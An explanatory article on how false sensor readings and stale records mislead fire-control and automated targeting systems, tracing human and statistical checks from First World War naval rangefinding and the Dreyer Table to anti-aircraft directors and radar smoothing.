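# Human checks on erroneous inputs to automated targeting and fire-control systems

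## How a wrong reading becomes a wrong aim

A fire-control system consists of the instruments, computers and people that work out where a weapon must point to hit a target. On a First World War battleship, it was a few optical rangefinders, a plotting table and a crowded room below decks. In a modern air-defence battery, it is a radar, software and operators at screens. Automated targeting is a broader term for machines that detect, identify, list or engage targets, with or without human approval.

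Automated targeting and fire-control systems turn sensor readings and stored records into a decision about where, or at what, to fire. Even when every part of such a system works as designed, the shot can be wrong because an input was false. Armed forces have mostly dealt with this through human checks, in which a person examines an input or a machine's output and has the power to reject it before firing. Over the past century or so, people have caught many false inputs this way, but they have also let some through and entered a few themselves.

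### From sensor to shot

*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Vol. 2*, a US Navy textbook from the 1950s, divides gunnery at sea into five steps. The crew finds the target's present position, computes how far the gun must point away from the line of sight, corrects for the tilt of the deck, sends the resulting angles to the guns, then watches where the shells fall and corrects the aim.

A ship at 30 knots moves almost 17 yards a second, or about 675 yards during a shell's 40-second flight, so the crew has to aim at where the ship will be when the shell lands. To predict that position, they measure the range repeatedly, work out the range rate (how many yards the range grows or shrinks each minute) and multiply it by the time of flight. According to the textbook, the machine's solution "can be no more accurate than the information you put into it". An error of 100 yards a minute in the rate puts a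 shot with a 40-second flight 67 yards off, and the error increases with the time of flight.

Targeting today follows the same basic sequence, with more steps. It starts with a reading from a radar, camera, sonar or rangefinder, or with a record, such as a database entry that gives a building's coordinates and use. A person can step in most easily at this point, because nothing else depends on the data yet. An operator can take the range again on a second instrument. An analyst can check the date on the record and ask for a newer photograph. Times need checking as well as positions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook with a long chapter on tracking, describes a radar message that arrives 0.03 seconds after the radar took the measurement. If software treats the arrival time as the measurement time, it puts a missile travelling at 600 metres a second 18 metres from its true position.

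In the next step, detection, software separates readings of real objects from noise. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes how camera trackers do this. A detector draws a box around each thing it finds in a video frame and gives it a confidence score, and the tracker discards boxes that score below a threshold. People mostly intervene in this step beforehand, by choosing the threshold. The tracker follows shadows if the threshold is too low and loses real vehicles if it is too high. As a compromise, many designs set a higher threshold for starting a new track than for continuing an old one.

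A track is the system's running record of one object's position and motion. With each new frame or radar sweep, the tracker predicts where each tracked object should be, matches new detections to those predictions, and opens a provisional track for any detection left over. It confirms a provisional track only after enough matching detections, for instance in three of the last five sweeps. That rule filters out a brief flicker but not an echo that returns from the same hillside on every sweep. When a confirmed track stops receiving readings, the tracker carries it forward on its predicted course for a while, so a symbol on the screen can briefly show a predicted position without a current measurement. An operator can drop a track, merge two tracks that describe one aircraft, or check which sensor last reported a track and when.

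The computer extrapolates the target's track to the moment when the shell or missile will arrive. A person can check this prediction against a separate calculation. On American warships, crews still plotted range against time to check the computer's range rate after mechanical computers had taken over the work. They could use the plot to detect a wrong estimate of the target's course or speed, but not a rangefinder error, because the ranges they plotted came from the rangefinder.

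Identification determines what the object is. The evidence may be its speed and height, its reply to a coded radio query, its outline in a picture, or an entry in a database. At this stage, a person can check another source, such as a radio call, a flight timetable, or somebody on the ground.

The officer who approves the shot usually gets the finished product, a labelled symbol or a line on a target list. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, advising on what networked vehicles should send one another, notes that finished tracks take the least bandwidth and leave the least room for correcting earlier errors. The officer is in much the same position as a vehicle receiving those tracks. The marginal confidence score and the four-year-old photograph entered the process several steps earlier, and the officer has less time to ask for them than anyone earlier in the chain had.

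At the moment of firing, a person can still hold fire or abort. Gunners have one more chance to catch an error, because a splash in the wrong place gives them a new measurement that is independent of the original. A missile that lands exactly on the wrong coordinates gives its crew no such signal. Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating that chain as a weapon system in its own right, which makes sense because an error in the database can misdirect a shot as surely as one in the launcher.

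A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot fire until they approve, and "on the loop" if it fires unless they stop it. The difference matters most when doubt, distraction or a dead headset keeps the person from acting, because only the on-the-loop system will then fire. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon with a supervisor on the loop fits that definition as long as the supervisor does not need to act.

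These terms describe how a force uses a weapon at least as much as how engineers built it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons in service can now operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use. The terms also don't describe what information the person has. A person in the loop who has only the symbol can approve a false track as easily as a true one.

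### Kinds of bad input

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Reading errors that are independent of one another and tend to average out | A rangefinder operator reads 30 yards long, then 20 short, then 10 short |
| Correlated noise | Reading errors that drift together, so that averaging removes little of them | The sun warms a rangefinder, and each range comes out a little longer than the last |
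| Outlier | A single reading far from what the others imply | An operator reads 9,700 yards on a dial that shows 9,200 |
| False track | A track for an object that does not exist, or is not what the system's label indicates | A radar echo off a building appears on the screen as an aircraft |
| Stale record | A stored fact that was once true and that nobody has updated | A database lists a barracks that became a clinic years ago |
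| Planted data | False information that an enemy supplies on purpose | A crew parks an inflatable tank where a drone will photograph it |

Averaging reduces random noise much more than correlated noise. If each range reading has a typical error of 100 yards and the errors are independent, the average of 25 readings has a typical error of 100/√25, or 20 yards, and more readings keep reducing it. If the errors share a common part, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, the variance of the average is 100² × (0.5 + 0.5/25), which gives a typical error of 72 yards. A thousand readings would reduce it only to 71 yards.

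A false track usually results from another bad input and then becomes an input to every later step. Stale records and planted data behave differently from noise. A stale record, like the one behind the strike on a school at Minab, Iran, in February 2026, is often a single precise entry with nothing to average it against. Planted data may be perfectly regular because the enemy benefits from making it so.

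### Five readings, one of them wrong

Suppose a target closes at a steady 200 yards a minute. Its true ranges at minutes 0 to 4 are 10,000, 9,800, 9,600, 9,400 and 9,200 yards. The operator reads the first four correctly but reads the fifth as 9,700. The shell will arrive at minute 5, when the target will be at 9,000 yards.

The standard way to get a rate from such readings is a least-squares line. Draw any straight line through a plot of range against time, and each reading has a residual, its distance above or below the line. Square the residuals, add them up, and choose the line with the smallest total. The five minutes average 2 and the five readings average 9,700 yards, so the slope is

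Σ(t − 2)(R − 9,700) / Σ(t − 2)² = −1,000 / 10 = −100,

where t is the minute and R the reading. The line gives a closing rate of 100 yards a minute instead of 200. At minute 5 it gives a range of 9,400 yards instead of 9,000, and the shell goes 400 yards over.

| Minute | True range | Reading | Least-squares line | Residual | Residual from median-slope line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | +100 | 0 |
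| 1 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9,600 | 9,600 | 9,700 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 9,400 | 9,400 | 9,600 | −200 | 0 |
| 4 | 9,200 | 9,700 | 9,500 | +200 | +500 |

Squaring the misses produces this result. The true line runs exactly through four readings and misses the fifth by 500 yards, so its squared misses total 250,000. The wrong line misses four of the five readings, but none by more than 200 yards, and its total of 100,000 makes it the better fit under the rule.

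The effect of a bad reading depends on its position in the sequence as well as its size. The least-squares forecast for minute 5 is a weighted sum of the five readings, with weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An error of 500 yards in the last reading moves the forecast by 400 yards. The same error at minute 2 moves it by only 100 yards, to 9,100, and does not change the estimated closing rate.

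Checking the residuals would not help a careful operator find the mistake, because the bad reading lies 200 yards above the line and the good reading before it lies 200 yards below. The line has shifted towards the bad reading and absorbed 300 of its 500 yards of error. At minute 2, the same error would leave a residual of +400 yards against −100 for each of the other readings, and anyone would spot it. An error in the newest reading therefore does the most damage to the aim and is the hardest to detect from the residuals.

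Statisticians say that readings at the ends of a series have leverage over the fitted line, and *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) describes it as well known that raw residuals can miss outliers at such points. In *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) call it masking when a bad reading distorts the fit enough to look ordinary itself, and swamping when the distortion makes a good reading look bad. The readings at minutes 4 and 3 are mild cases of masking and swamping, respectively.

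Rousseeuw and Hubert's simplest illustration uses five measurements of a length, all near 6.3 until a misplaced decimal point turns one into 63.1. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The bad value scores only 1.79 and passes, because it raises the mean and inflates the standard deviation. With five readings, no value can score above 1.79 on that test. When Rousseeuw and Hubert replace the mean and standard deviation with median-based equivalents, the bad value scores about 1,277.

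Waiting another minute would help the gunner too. If the operator reads minute 5 correctly and someone refits the line to all six readings, the residual at minute 4 grows to about +350, while the next largest is −190. But a crew under fire may not have time to wait.

The median works without the wait. This method calculates the slope between every pair of readings, and five readings make ten pairs. Six pairs contain only good readings, and all six give a closing rate of 200 yards a minute. The four pairs that include the bad reading give closing rates of 75 and 33 and opening rates of 50 and 300. The median of the ten slopes is still a closing rate of 200. A line with that slope, set at the median height, reaches 9,000 yards at minute 5 and leaves the bad reading clearly visible, 500 yards off the line.

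This method, the Theil–Sen estimator, tolerates errors in up to about 29 per cent of the data, which here means one of the five readings. If the operator's reading at minute 3 had also been 500 yards too long, the median slope would give a closing rate of about 54 yards a minute, hardly better than the 50 from least squares.

### Smoothing, gating and the limit they share

Smoothing combines many noisy readings into one estimate. One method is to fit a least-squares line. Early naval plotters drew a line by eye, which they called fairing. Many modern trackers use a Kalman filter, a formula that blends each new reading with a running prediction and gives more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. All these methods reduce random noise, but an outlier still affects the estimate to varying degrees.

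Gating is meant to exclude outliers. The tracker compares each reading with the predicted value before using it, and rejects it if the gap is too wide. In the example, the first four readings predict 9,200 yards at minute 4, so the bad reading is 500 yards off. Whether the gate rejects it depends on how much scatter the designers expect. A common test squares the gap, divides it by the expected variance, and rejects the reading if the result exceeds a limit that 99 per cent of sound readings would fall within. For a single quantity such as range, the limit is 6.63. If the expected scatter is 100 yards, the bad reading scores 25 and the gate rejects it. If the expected scatter is 200 yards, it scores 6.25 and the gate accepts it.

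Both wide and narrow gates cause trouble. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) does not widen its drone tracker's gate, because in earlier work a wider gate had let in returns from the wrong angle and severely reduced accuracy. When a target turns, however, its true readings no longer fit the predicted motion and a narrow gate rejects them. *Deep Uncertainty-aware Tracking for Maneuvering Targets* (2024) reports that conventional trackers are then prone to drop the track at once. Rejected readings can also produce false tracks. In dense clutter, traditional algorithms often mistake false alarms outside the gate for new targets, and false tracks multiply, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Underwater Acoustic Target Positioning and Tracking* (2025).

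Robust estimates, such as the median slope, fit the bulk of the data, so outliers stand out. Some tolerate more bad data than the median slope. Rousseeuw's least trimmed squares, for example, leaves the largest squared residuals out of the sum and can cope with nearly half the readings being wrong. Robust methods usually lose some precision when the data are clean, but this is a small drawback in gunnery if bad readings are at all common.

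These methods test whether the readings agree with one another, but none of them can tell whether the readings are true. Suppose the rangefinder in the example drifts, so that it is correct at minute 0 and then reads a further 100 yards too long each minute. The readings are 10,000, 9,900, 9,800, 9,700 and 9,600. They fall on a straight line, so every residual is zero, every reading passes the gate, and all ten pairs give the same slope. The calculated closing rate is 100 yards a minute and the forecast for minute 5 is 9,500 yards, which is worse than the forecast from the single outlier. A rangefinder that always reads 500 yards too long would also pass.

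More elaborate gates have the same weakness. *Continuous Ground-Truth Construction and a Recovery Policy for Air--Water Robotic Tracking* (2026) describes a camera tracker that accepts a detection only if it passes four tests. One uses a confidence score for the object's appearance, and the other three check that its position and size have not changed too abruptly. A good decoy on a moving trailer could pass all four.

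Extra sensors help only if they do not share the fault. Two independent rangefinders, each accurate to 100 yards, give a combined range accurate to about 71 yards. If both sit on a mount that has slipped, they give the same wrong range, but software that treats them as independent still reports the smaller error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends cautious formulas for combining estimates whose correlation is unknown. These formulas stop the system from overstating its precision, but they do not detect the slipped mount. To detect it, someone needs an independent check, which uses a source that does not share the error, such as a rangefinder on another mast. A stale record could be checked against last week's photograph or by phoning someone in the town, but not against a second database that copied its entry from the first.

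Rousseeuw and Hubert stress that outliers are not necessarily errors. In one of their examples, four correctly measured giant stars make a least-squares line slope the wrong way. At sea, a range of 9,700 yards at minute 4 might be a misreading or the first sign that the enemy has turned away. Using the median slope means treating it as a misreading in either case. An officer with only the same five ranges can do no better, but a lookout who has watched the enemy ship hold its course can say that the fifth range is wrong.

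## Early fire control: naval plotting rooms and anti-aircraft directors, 1905 to 1945

Navies began to struggle with doubtful range readings soon after 1900. In the 1890s, their ships practised and fought mostly at 1,500 to 3,000 yards, where a gunner could aim more or less by eye. Most of the fighting in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905 was at 5,000 to 6,500 yards, as Carlson recounts in *Development of Optical Rangefinders* (2024), and within another decade gunners were trying to hit targets at 15,000 yards or more. At those distances they depended on a stream of range readings from an instrument, and these readings often disagreed.

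### Why the ranges scattered

An optical rangefinder measures distance by triangulation. The US Navy manual chapter *Rangefinders* describes the triangle: the base is the distance between two windows, one at each end of the instrument, and the long sides are the lines of sight from the windows to the target. With a coincidence rangefinder, the operator turns a knob until two partial images of the enemy ship line up. With a stereoscopic one, the operator uses both eyes and brings a floating mark to what looks like the ship's distance. Either way, the operator is judging a very small angle, and Carlson gives a formula for the error that results:

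Range error = θR² / (206,265 × B × M)

Here θ is the smallest angle the operator can distinguish, in seconds of arc. R is the range and B the length of the base, both in yards, and M is the magnification. The number 206,265 converts seconds of arc to radians. Because the formula squares the range, doubling the distance to the target quadruples the error. The accepted standard for θ was 12 seconds, which gives these errors for some instruments of the First World War:

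| Rangefinder | Base (yards) | Magnification | Error at 10,000 yards | Error at 15,000 yards | Error at 20,000 yards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British FA 2 | 1.5 | 24 | 162 | 364 | 646 |
| British FQ 2 | 3 | 28 | 69 | 156 | 277 |
| British FT 24 | 5 | 28 | 42 | 93 | 166 |
| German Bg 3m (θ = 10) | 3.28 | 25 | 59 | 133 | 236 |

The last row uses 10 seconds of arc because the German navy accepted only operators who could distinguish an angle that small, and fewer than 5 per cent of people could meet its eyesight standards. At this value, the formula gives an error of 181 yards at 17,490 yards, almost exactly the 180 yards that Paul Schmalenbach quotes in a history of German naval artillery. British and American experts who tested German rangefinders found them about as good as their own. Carlson thinks this is because the tests did not include the German operators. According to the formula,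 choosing people with better eyesight reduced the error as much as making the instrument a fifth longer.

In battle the errors were larger. Naval Gazing's *Rangekeeping Part 1* (2019) puts the scatter at up to several hundred yards at expected battle ranges. The formula assumes a steady instrument and a clear view, but rangefinder crews in the North Sea often had neither. Jutland 1916's *Range Finding and Course Plotting* mentions mist, low cloud, spray, rolling and engine vibration. Higher magnification should reduce the error, but it also enlarges the shaking and haze, which is probably why the gunnery officer of the British battlecruiser *Tiger* found medium-powered glasses far more effective than very high-powered ones.

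Some ships averaged readings from several instruments. The German battlecruiser *Derfflinger* had seven stereoscopic rangefinders, each with one man to read the range and another to set it on a telegraph, and a central transmitter took the average. Averaging seven independent readings with errors of 180 yards reduces the error to about 68 yards. But the average also included any gross mistake. If one man set a figure 1,400 yards too high, the average rose by 200 yards, and nobody who saw only the average could tell why.

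### Measuring the rate or estimating it

A crew could get the range rate from the readings themselves, as the slope of a line through the plotted ranges, but this took many readings. According to Naval Gazing, a typical rangefinder could take about four ranges a minute, and fewer in battle. Suppose each range has an independent error of 200 yards. A least-squares line through one minute's readings then has a typical slope error of about 250 yards a minute, which is more than many of the rates a crew would want to measure. Two minutes of readings reduce the error to about 100 yards a minute, and four minutes to about 40, but only if the enemy holds a steady course throughout.

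The other approach was to estimate the enemy's course and speed by eye, calculate the resulting range rate, and correct the estimate as ranges came in. In 1902, Lieutenant John Dumaresq of the Royal Navy began work on an instrument for this, the Dumaresq. A bar across a dial represented the firing ship's course and speed, and a pointer hanging from the bar represented the target's. With both set, the tip of the pointer showed how the target was moving relative to the firing ship. The operator turned the dial to the target's bearing and read two speeds from its grid, one along the line of sight (the range rate) and one across it.

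The Dumaresq could be worked in either direction. An operator who knew the range rate and the speed across could set those and read off the enemy's course and speed, a procedure called a cross-cut. An implausible result, such as a battleship moving at 40 knots, meant that something in the readings was wrong.

When the two methods were tried against each other, the Dumaresq did significantly better, which Naval Gazing attributes to the scatter in the ranges. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. One knot is about 34 yards a minute, so misjudging the enemy's speed by 2 knots puts the range rate off by at most 68 yards a minute. Misjudging the course by 10 degrees matters most when the enemy is broadside on. At 20 knots, the error is then about 117 yards a minute, compared with 10 when the enemy is steaming straight at the observer. A mediocre estimate could therefore be about as good as two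 minutes of plotting, and the crew had it immediately.

Neither method supplied a range for the 15 seconds or more between readings. The Royal Navy filled this gap with the Vickers Clock, a clockwork device in which a disc turned at constant speed and drove a small roller. The roller spun faster the closer it sat to the disc's rim. An operator set the starting range and the range rate, and the clock's hand then moved to show the present range. The hand moved just as smoothly if the rate was wrong. Changing the rate while the clock was running could damage the disc, so the clock was poorly suited to a fight in which either ship was turning.

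### The Dreyer Table and the Argo system

Arthur Pollen, managing director of the Linotype printing-machinery company, was appalled by a gunnery practice he watched off Malta in 1900. He set the company's engineers to work on the problem and came to favour plotting the target's range and bearing together on a map. If the crew allowed for their own ship's movement, the plotted track would show the enemy's true course and speed.

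This method was elegant, but it mixed two sources of error. A one-degree error in the bearing moves the plotted position sideways by 87 yards at a range of 5,000 yards and 175 yards at 10,000. A ship yaws by more than one degree in a moderate sea, and compasses in 1900 could not separate the yaw from the target's motion. Pollen added a gyroscope to solve this, but it needed years of development. Trials in 1905 and 1906 failed, though they showed promise.

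Frederic Dreyer, a naval gunnery officer, used a simpler plot that recorded only range against time. According to Naval Gazing's *Rangekeeping Part 2* (2019), Dreyer recognised that fast-changing range rates were possible but not very likely in action, so a line through the points would usually be good enough. A second plot, of bearing against time, was added around 1910. Because the two plots were separate, a wrong bearing could not introduce an error into the range plot.

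Dreyer combined the plots with a clock and a Dumaresq in one large machine, the Dreyer Table. On its range plot, the operator drew a smooth line through the scattered points and ignored any that looked absurd. Later designers would use separate formulas for these two jobs, smoothing and gating. The table also drew a line on the same sheet showing the range that the clock was currently producing. If this line diverged from the points, the crew could see it and correct the rate.

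Pollen's finished system, named Argo after the company that made it, left less to the crew. The Argo Clock used an improved disc drive whose rate could change while it ran, and it kept recalculating the range rate as the two ships changed position. It could therefore keep working when smoke or mist prevented the rangefinders from taking ranges. According to Naval Gazing, the Argo Clock was much better than Dreyer's system when rates were high and changing, but Dreyer's plot was more effective at showing disagreements between predicted and observed ranges.

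In trials, an experienced gunnery officer with a Dreyer Table could usually match the Argo's results. The officers concerned distrusted complicated machinery and thought people would be more reliable, while Pollen wanted to eliminate human error. Both had a point. The Dreyer Table's performance depended on the experienced officer, so these trials could not show how it would perform with someone tired or badly trained. Some officers also aggravated the machine's mechanical faults by adding unauthorised attachments of their own design, which increased the load on it.

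The original Dreyer Table and early service models plotted rangefinder readings automatically. Against the general trend towards automation, the navy later switched to keyboards, on which men entered the readings by hand. The usual explanation is that a keyboard could plot ranges from several rangefinders. That is a good reason in itself, because more readings give a better line and make a single bad instrument easier to spot. The change also meant that a person handled each reading before it was plotted, and could query a strange figure or mistype a good one. There is no sign that the Admiralty made the change in order to have the figures checked.

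The choice between the two systems became notorious because of the Battle of Jutland in 1916. *Dreadnought Gunnery and the Battle of Jutland*, by Brooks, counts no more than eleven hits by the British battlecruisers in the opening action and at least thirty-four by their opponents. Historian Jon Sumida wrote the leading study of why the Royal Navy bought Dreyer's system instead of Pollen's, and many historians came to see that purchase as a cause of the disaster. One critic quoted by Brooks complained that the Dreyer system took observed and estimated data and added "manual delays and mechanical errors". Another pointed out that *Queen Mary*, which shot best among the British battlecruisers, had Pollen's Argo Clock.

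The *Queen Mary* example is weaker evidence about data than it looks. Jutland 1916 lists the ship with a Dreyer Table Mark II, a model built around Pollen's clock. Its good shooting might be evidence in favor of the clock, which carried the range forward. It is little evidence that Pollen's way of plotting readings was better or worse than Dreyer's, and one ship in one battle is a small sample.

In his revisionist account, Brooks disputes that the Dreyer Tables contributed to the British losses, and other defenders have blamed the tactics of Vice-Admiral David Beatty, who commanded the battlecruisers. According to Naval Gazing, the battlecruisers also had poor visibility. Haze would have produced bad ranges and long gaps for either system. The Argo Clock would have coped better with the gaps, but an operator at a Dreyer plot might have been more likely to spot the bad ranges. Hits at Jutland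 also depended on visibility, training and tactics, so they do not show which system handled poor data better. From 1927, the standard equipment in new British ships was based on Pollen's ideas.

### The American rangekeeper

The US Navy also began by plotting ranges on paper. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* describes the Navy's Mark 2 plotting board of 1911, on which a range scale moved down at a fixed speed while a plotter marked the average of several rangefinders' readings. The plotter joined the points into a "mean range line", whose slope gave the range rate. A second line, parallel to the first and offset by the corrections for wind, movement and other factors, gave the range to set on the gunsights.

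If the rangefinders lost the target for a while, the plotter extended the line. The textbook gives the example of a 40-second gap, with little or no loss of accuracy expected. That is true if the enemy holds a straight course, but if the enemy turns during the gap, the extended line is wrong and nothing in its appearance shows the error.

Hand plotting also took time, so the range could be out of date before it was used. Someone had to read it off the plot, pass it to the guns and set it on the sights before anyone could fire, an interval crews called dead time. The plotter allowed for this by mentally moving the line forward by an amount learned from experience. At a closing rate of 200 yards a minute, a plotter who allowed 15 seconds when the gun crew took 30 would put the shell 50 yards over. Navigators had a similar problem on a larger scale when working out a ship's run to the start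 of a firing practice. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Universal Drafting Machine as a Battle Approach Instrument* (1922) suggests starting the stopwatch when the plotting begins, so that the time spent drawing does not affect the result. The ship in its example covers 700 yards a minute. According to the article, practice should make this precaution unnecessary at long ranges, but the course and position should still be checked repeatedly on the way.

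By 1916, the navy's ordnance bureau was discussing a replacement for hand plotting with the inventor Hannibal Ford. According to Weapons and Warfare, this was because hand plotting was slow and prone to error, and the crew had to recalculate the range rates whenever the firing ship turned. Ford's Rangekeeper Mark I calculated the rates continuously, allowed for the ship's own turns, and let the fire-control officer give more attention to other things.

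The navy's manual chapter on a later version, *Rangekeeper Mark I, Mod. 3*, is unusually frank about the quality of the data. It says the machine would give the right answer continuously if the mechanism were perfect and every input correct, and that crews can count on neither. It then sorts the inputs by how far the operator should trust them:

| Input | How the manual treats it |
|---|---|
| Own ship's course and speed | Assumed accurate |
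| Target's bearing relative to the ship | Easy to observe continuously, and assumed accurate |
| Present range | "May be greatly in error", depending on visibility, distance and so on |
| Target's course and speed | Estimated, and "may be greatly in error" |

From these inputs, the machine splits each ship's motion into a part along the line of fire and a part across it. It adds the parts along the line to get the range rate. It adds the parts across the line to get a sideways speed, then divides that by the range to get the rate at which the bearing changes. The machine adds up these changes over time to keep a running prediction of the present range and bearing, which the manual calls the generated values. The crew checks these values against readings from the rangefinders and bearing sights.

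A graphic plotter on top of the machine was used to compare ranges. A motor moved a sheet of paper at a steady speed while a pencil traced the generated range. The plotter operator, wearing a telephone headset connected to the rangefinders, marked each range as it came in and drew a smooth mean line through the marks. If the settings were right and the rangefinder readings excellent, the two lines coincided.

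If the lines were parallel but apart, the machine had the right range rate but a different range from the rangefinders. If the lines had different slopes, the range rates differed. In that case, the manual tells the operator to conclude that, if the rangefinders' rate is correct, the machine's rate is wrong, and so is its setting for the target's course, speed or both.

A single slope could not show which setting to change. A target doing 20 knots on a course 30 degrees off the line of fire closes at 17.3 knots, but so does one doing 24.5 knots at 45 degrees, so an operator who had wrongly set the second pair of values would still see parallel lines on the plotter. The error would show in the bearing, because the real target crosses the line of fire at 10 knots and the imaginary one at 17.3, a difference of almost a degree a minute at 15,000 yards. The machine compared the generated bearing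 with the observed one and, when they differed, moved a vertical wire across a dial in the direction the operator should shift the target's settings. The operator adjusted course and speed by trial and error until the range lines ran parallel and the wire stayed still.

This arrangement has no redundant information. The operator uses two measured rates to find two unknowns, the target's course and speed, and some combination of course and speed will fit any pair of rates, including a false pair. Suppose the target is broadside on at 20 knots and the rangefinders drift, so that the range appears to open by 100 yards a minute when it is really steady. The operator can satisfy both checks by turning the imaginary target about 8 degrees away and adding a fraction of a knot to its speed. This would replace correct settings with incorrect ones, and nothing on the machine would look wrong. The manual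 assumes that the firing ship's own speed is accurate, but an error in it could have the same effect.

According to the manual, the operator in practice relied largely on a third source, the spotter's estimate of the target's course. The spotter was an officer high on the mast who could see the enemy ship, so this estimate did not depend on the rangefinders. It was rough, and an 8-degree error might easily get past it, but it could expose a large error that both instrument checks had missed.

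Scatter in the readings also limited the checks. With four readings a minute and errors of 200 yards, a two-minute plot could not reliably distinguish a closing rate of 400 yards a minute from one of 300. Averaging readings from four good rangefinders would halve the uncertainty. An operator who corrected the machine after every few readings would mostly be copying the rangefinders' noise into it, but waiting for a clear difference might mean firing on a wrong rate for several minutes. The manual gives no rule for how long to wait, so operators had to judge this from experience, as they did when deciding which marks on the paper to ignore.

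*Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* describes hand plotting as "slow, difficult, and inexact in many ways". American crews had once used the plot to produce the range rate, but by the 1950s they used it only to check the machine's figure.

### Shell splashes

Shells could miss even when every earlier step had been done correctly, because of wind, worn gun barrels or a rangefinder that always read long. The splashes showed the combined effect. Naval Gazing's *Spotting* (2020) explains how the Royal Navy used them. The guns fired a salvo, and the spotter first corrected the aim left or right, since it is hard to tell whether a splash is beyond a ship unless the two are in line. The spotter then judged only whether the shells had fallen short or over.

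The crew used fixed rules to turn that judgement into a correction. The first step was 400 yards. If the next salvo fell on the same side, they applied another 400 yards, and once the splashes had crossed the target they came back by 200 and, if necessary, by 100. If the first salvo was centred 650 yards short of the enemy, these corrections would bring the next three to 250 short, 150 over and 50 short. British 15-inch shells typically spread over about 200 yards at a range of 12,000 yards, so the fourth salvo would land on both sides of the target. Gunners called this a straddle, and once they had one, hits would eventually follow.

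The British rules allowed for spotters who could reliably report the direction of a miss but not its distance. The US Navy believed its spotters could judge how far a salvo had missed by, but the British did not, and wrote their procedure to work without that judgement.

Firing in salvos also helped the spotter discount outliers. Sometimes one shell fell far from the rest, usually because the gun's crew had loaded a powder bag the wrong way round or set a sight incorrectly. If four shells landed, the spotter could see which splash did not belong and average the others by eye. The spotter could not tell a wild shot from a good one with only one or two splashes, and the whole ship might adjust its aim because of one gun crew's mistake.

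Splashes could show that the aim was off, but not which part of the chain was at fault. If a ship's salvoes had been straddling the target and then started to fall beyond it, the range, the range rate, or both might be wrong. The British rule was to correct both at once, typically changing the rate by half as much as the range, as in "Down 200 yards, rate down 100 yards a minute." This was a sensible guess at the cause, but if it was wrong, the new rate would carry later salvoes away from the target again.

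The check was also slow. If each shell took 40 seconds to arrive, the four salvoes in the example took at least two minutes and 40 seconds. Ships could save time by firing a "ladder", several salvoes at deliberately different ranges without waiting for each to land. The Germans did this effectively at Jutland, and the British adopted a version afterwards. But with several salvoes in the air, the spotter could correct for the wrong one. The Royal Navy gave spotters a buzzer timed to sound when their own salvo was due to land. Most navies eventually put dye in their shells so that ships firing at the same target could each recognise their own splashes.

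An enemy captain could interfere with the spotter's check by steering toward the last splashes, since the corrected salvo would probably fall elsewhere. Small American warships used this method, known as chasing splashes, against a much larger Japanese force off Samar in 1944 and survived longer than expected. The spotter's report was correct each time, but the target had moved by the time the next shells arrived.

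Late in the Second World War, radar could detect shell splashes, even at night. At Surigao Strait in 1944, the battleship *Maryland*, which had older radar than other ships present, found its target by taking ranges to the splashes of their shells. *Maryland* therefore relied on the other ships' choice of target. If they had been firing at the wrong thing, the range to their splashes would not have revealed it.

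### Aircraft and the men who matched pointers

Aircraft gave gun crews far less time than ships did. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covered nearly 100 yards a second, so if a shell took 20 seconds to arrive, the gunners had to aim almost 2,000 yards ahead of the bomber. No plotter could draw a line and measure its slope quickly enough. Bracketing was of little use either, because the bomber would be overhead or gone after a few corrections.

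Between the wars, the Sperry Gyroscope Company built mechanical computers called directors for the US Army's anti-aircraft guns. Two trackers followed a target aircraft through telescopes, one tracking its direction and the other its elevation, and a separate crew measured its height. The director converted these readings into a position on a flat map, calculated how fast that position was moving, and multiplied the speed by the shell's time of flight. It assumed that the aircraft would fly straight and level at a constant speed until the shell arrived.

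Several other operators worked at the director without looking at the sky. Each watched a dial where one pointer showed a value the mechanism had calculated, and turned a handwheel until a second pointer matched it, which passed the value to the next stage. The delicate calculating parts could not drive the heavier ones, and Sperry's engineers found people more practical for this than the motors then available.

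The pointer matchers did a purely mechanical job. They could add errors by lagging or overshooting, and a steady hand could smooth out some of a pointer's jitter. But they couldn't recognize a false value if the pointer moved to it smoothly, because they had no second source to compare it with. The trackers and the height crew were better placed to notice errors, because they could see whether their instruments were on an aircraft and whether it was the right one.

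The M-9 director from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which the US Army adopted in 1942, did the same calculations with voltages. Electric motors took over the pointer matching and moved the guns. The SCR-584 radar, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, automated much of the tracking as well. An operator found and selected an echo, and the antenna then followed it in direction and elevation. In the original design, an operator still tracked the range by hand.

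In about fifteen years, most of the manual work between the first sighting and the gun had disappeared. Operators still had to make decisions from a spot on a screen, and these were harder than keeping two pointers level. They had to decide whether an echo was an aircraft, whether it was hostile, whether the radar was still following the same one, and whether to fire.

The combination had its best-known success in the summer of 1944, against the V-1 flying bombs launched at London. The guns also had a new fuze that set off the shell near its target, which removed another error, in the timing of the burst. The director's calculations were based on a target keeping a steady course and speed, which the V-1 did but a bomber pilot under fire had good reason not to do.

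### Smoothing by circuit

When a radar supplied readings directly to a director, a circuit rather than a person had to smooth them. Ralph Blackman, Hendrik Bode and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories set out the theory in 1946, in *Data Smoothing and Prediction in Fire-Control Systems*. They treated tracking as a communications problem, in which the aircraft's real motion was the signal and the tracking errors were noise. A good circuit would pass as much of the signal and as little of the noise as possible.

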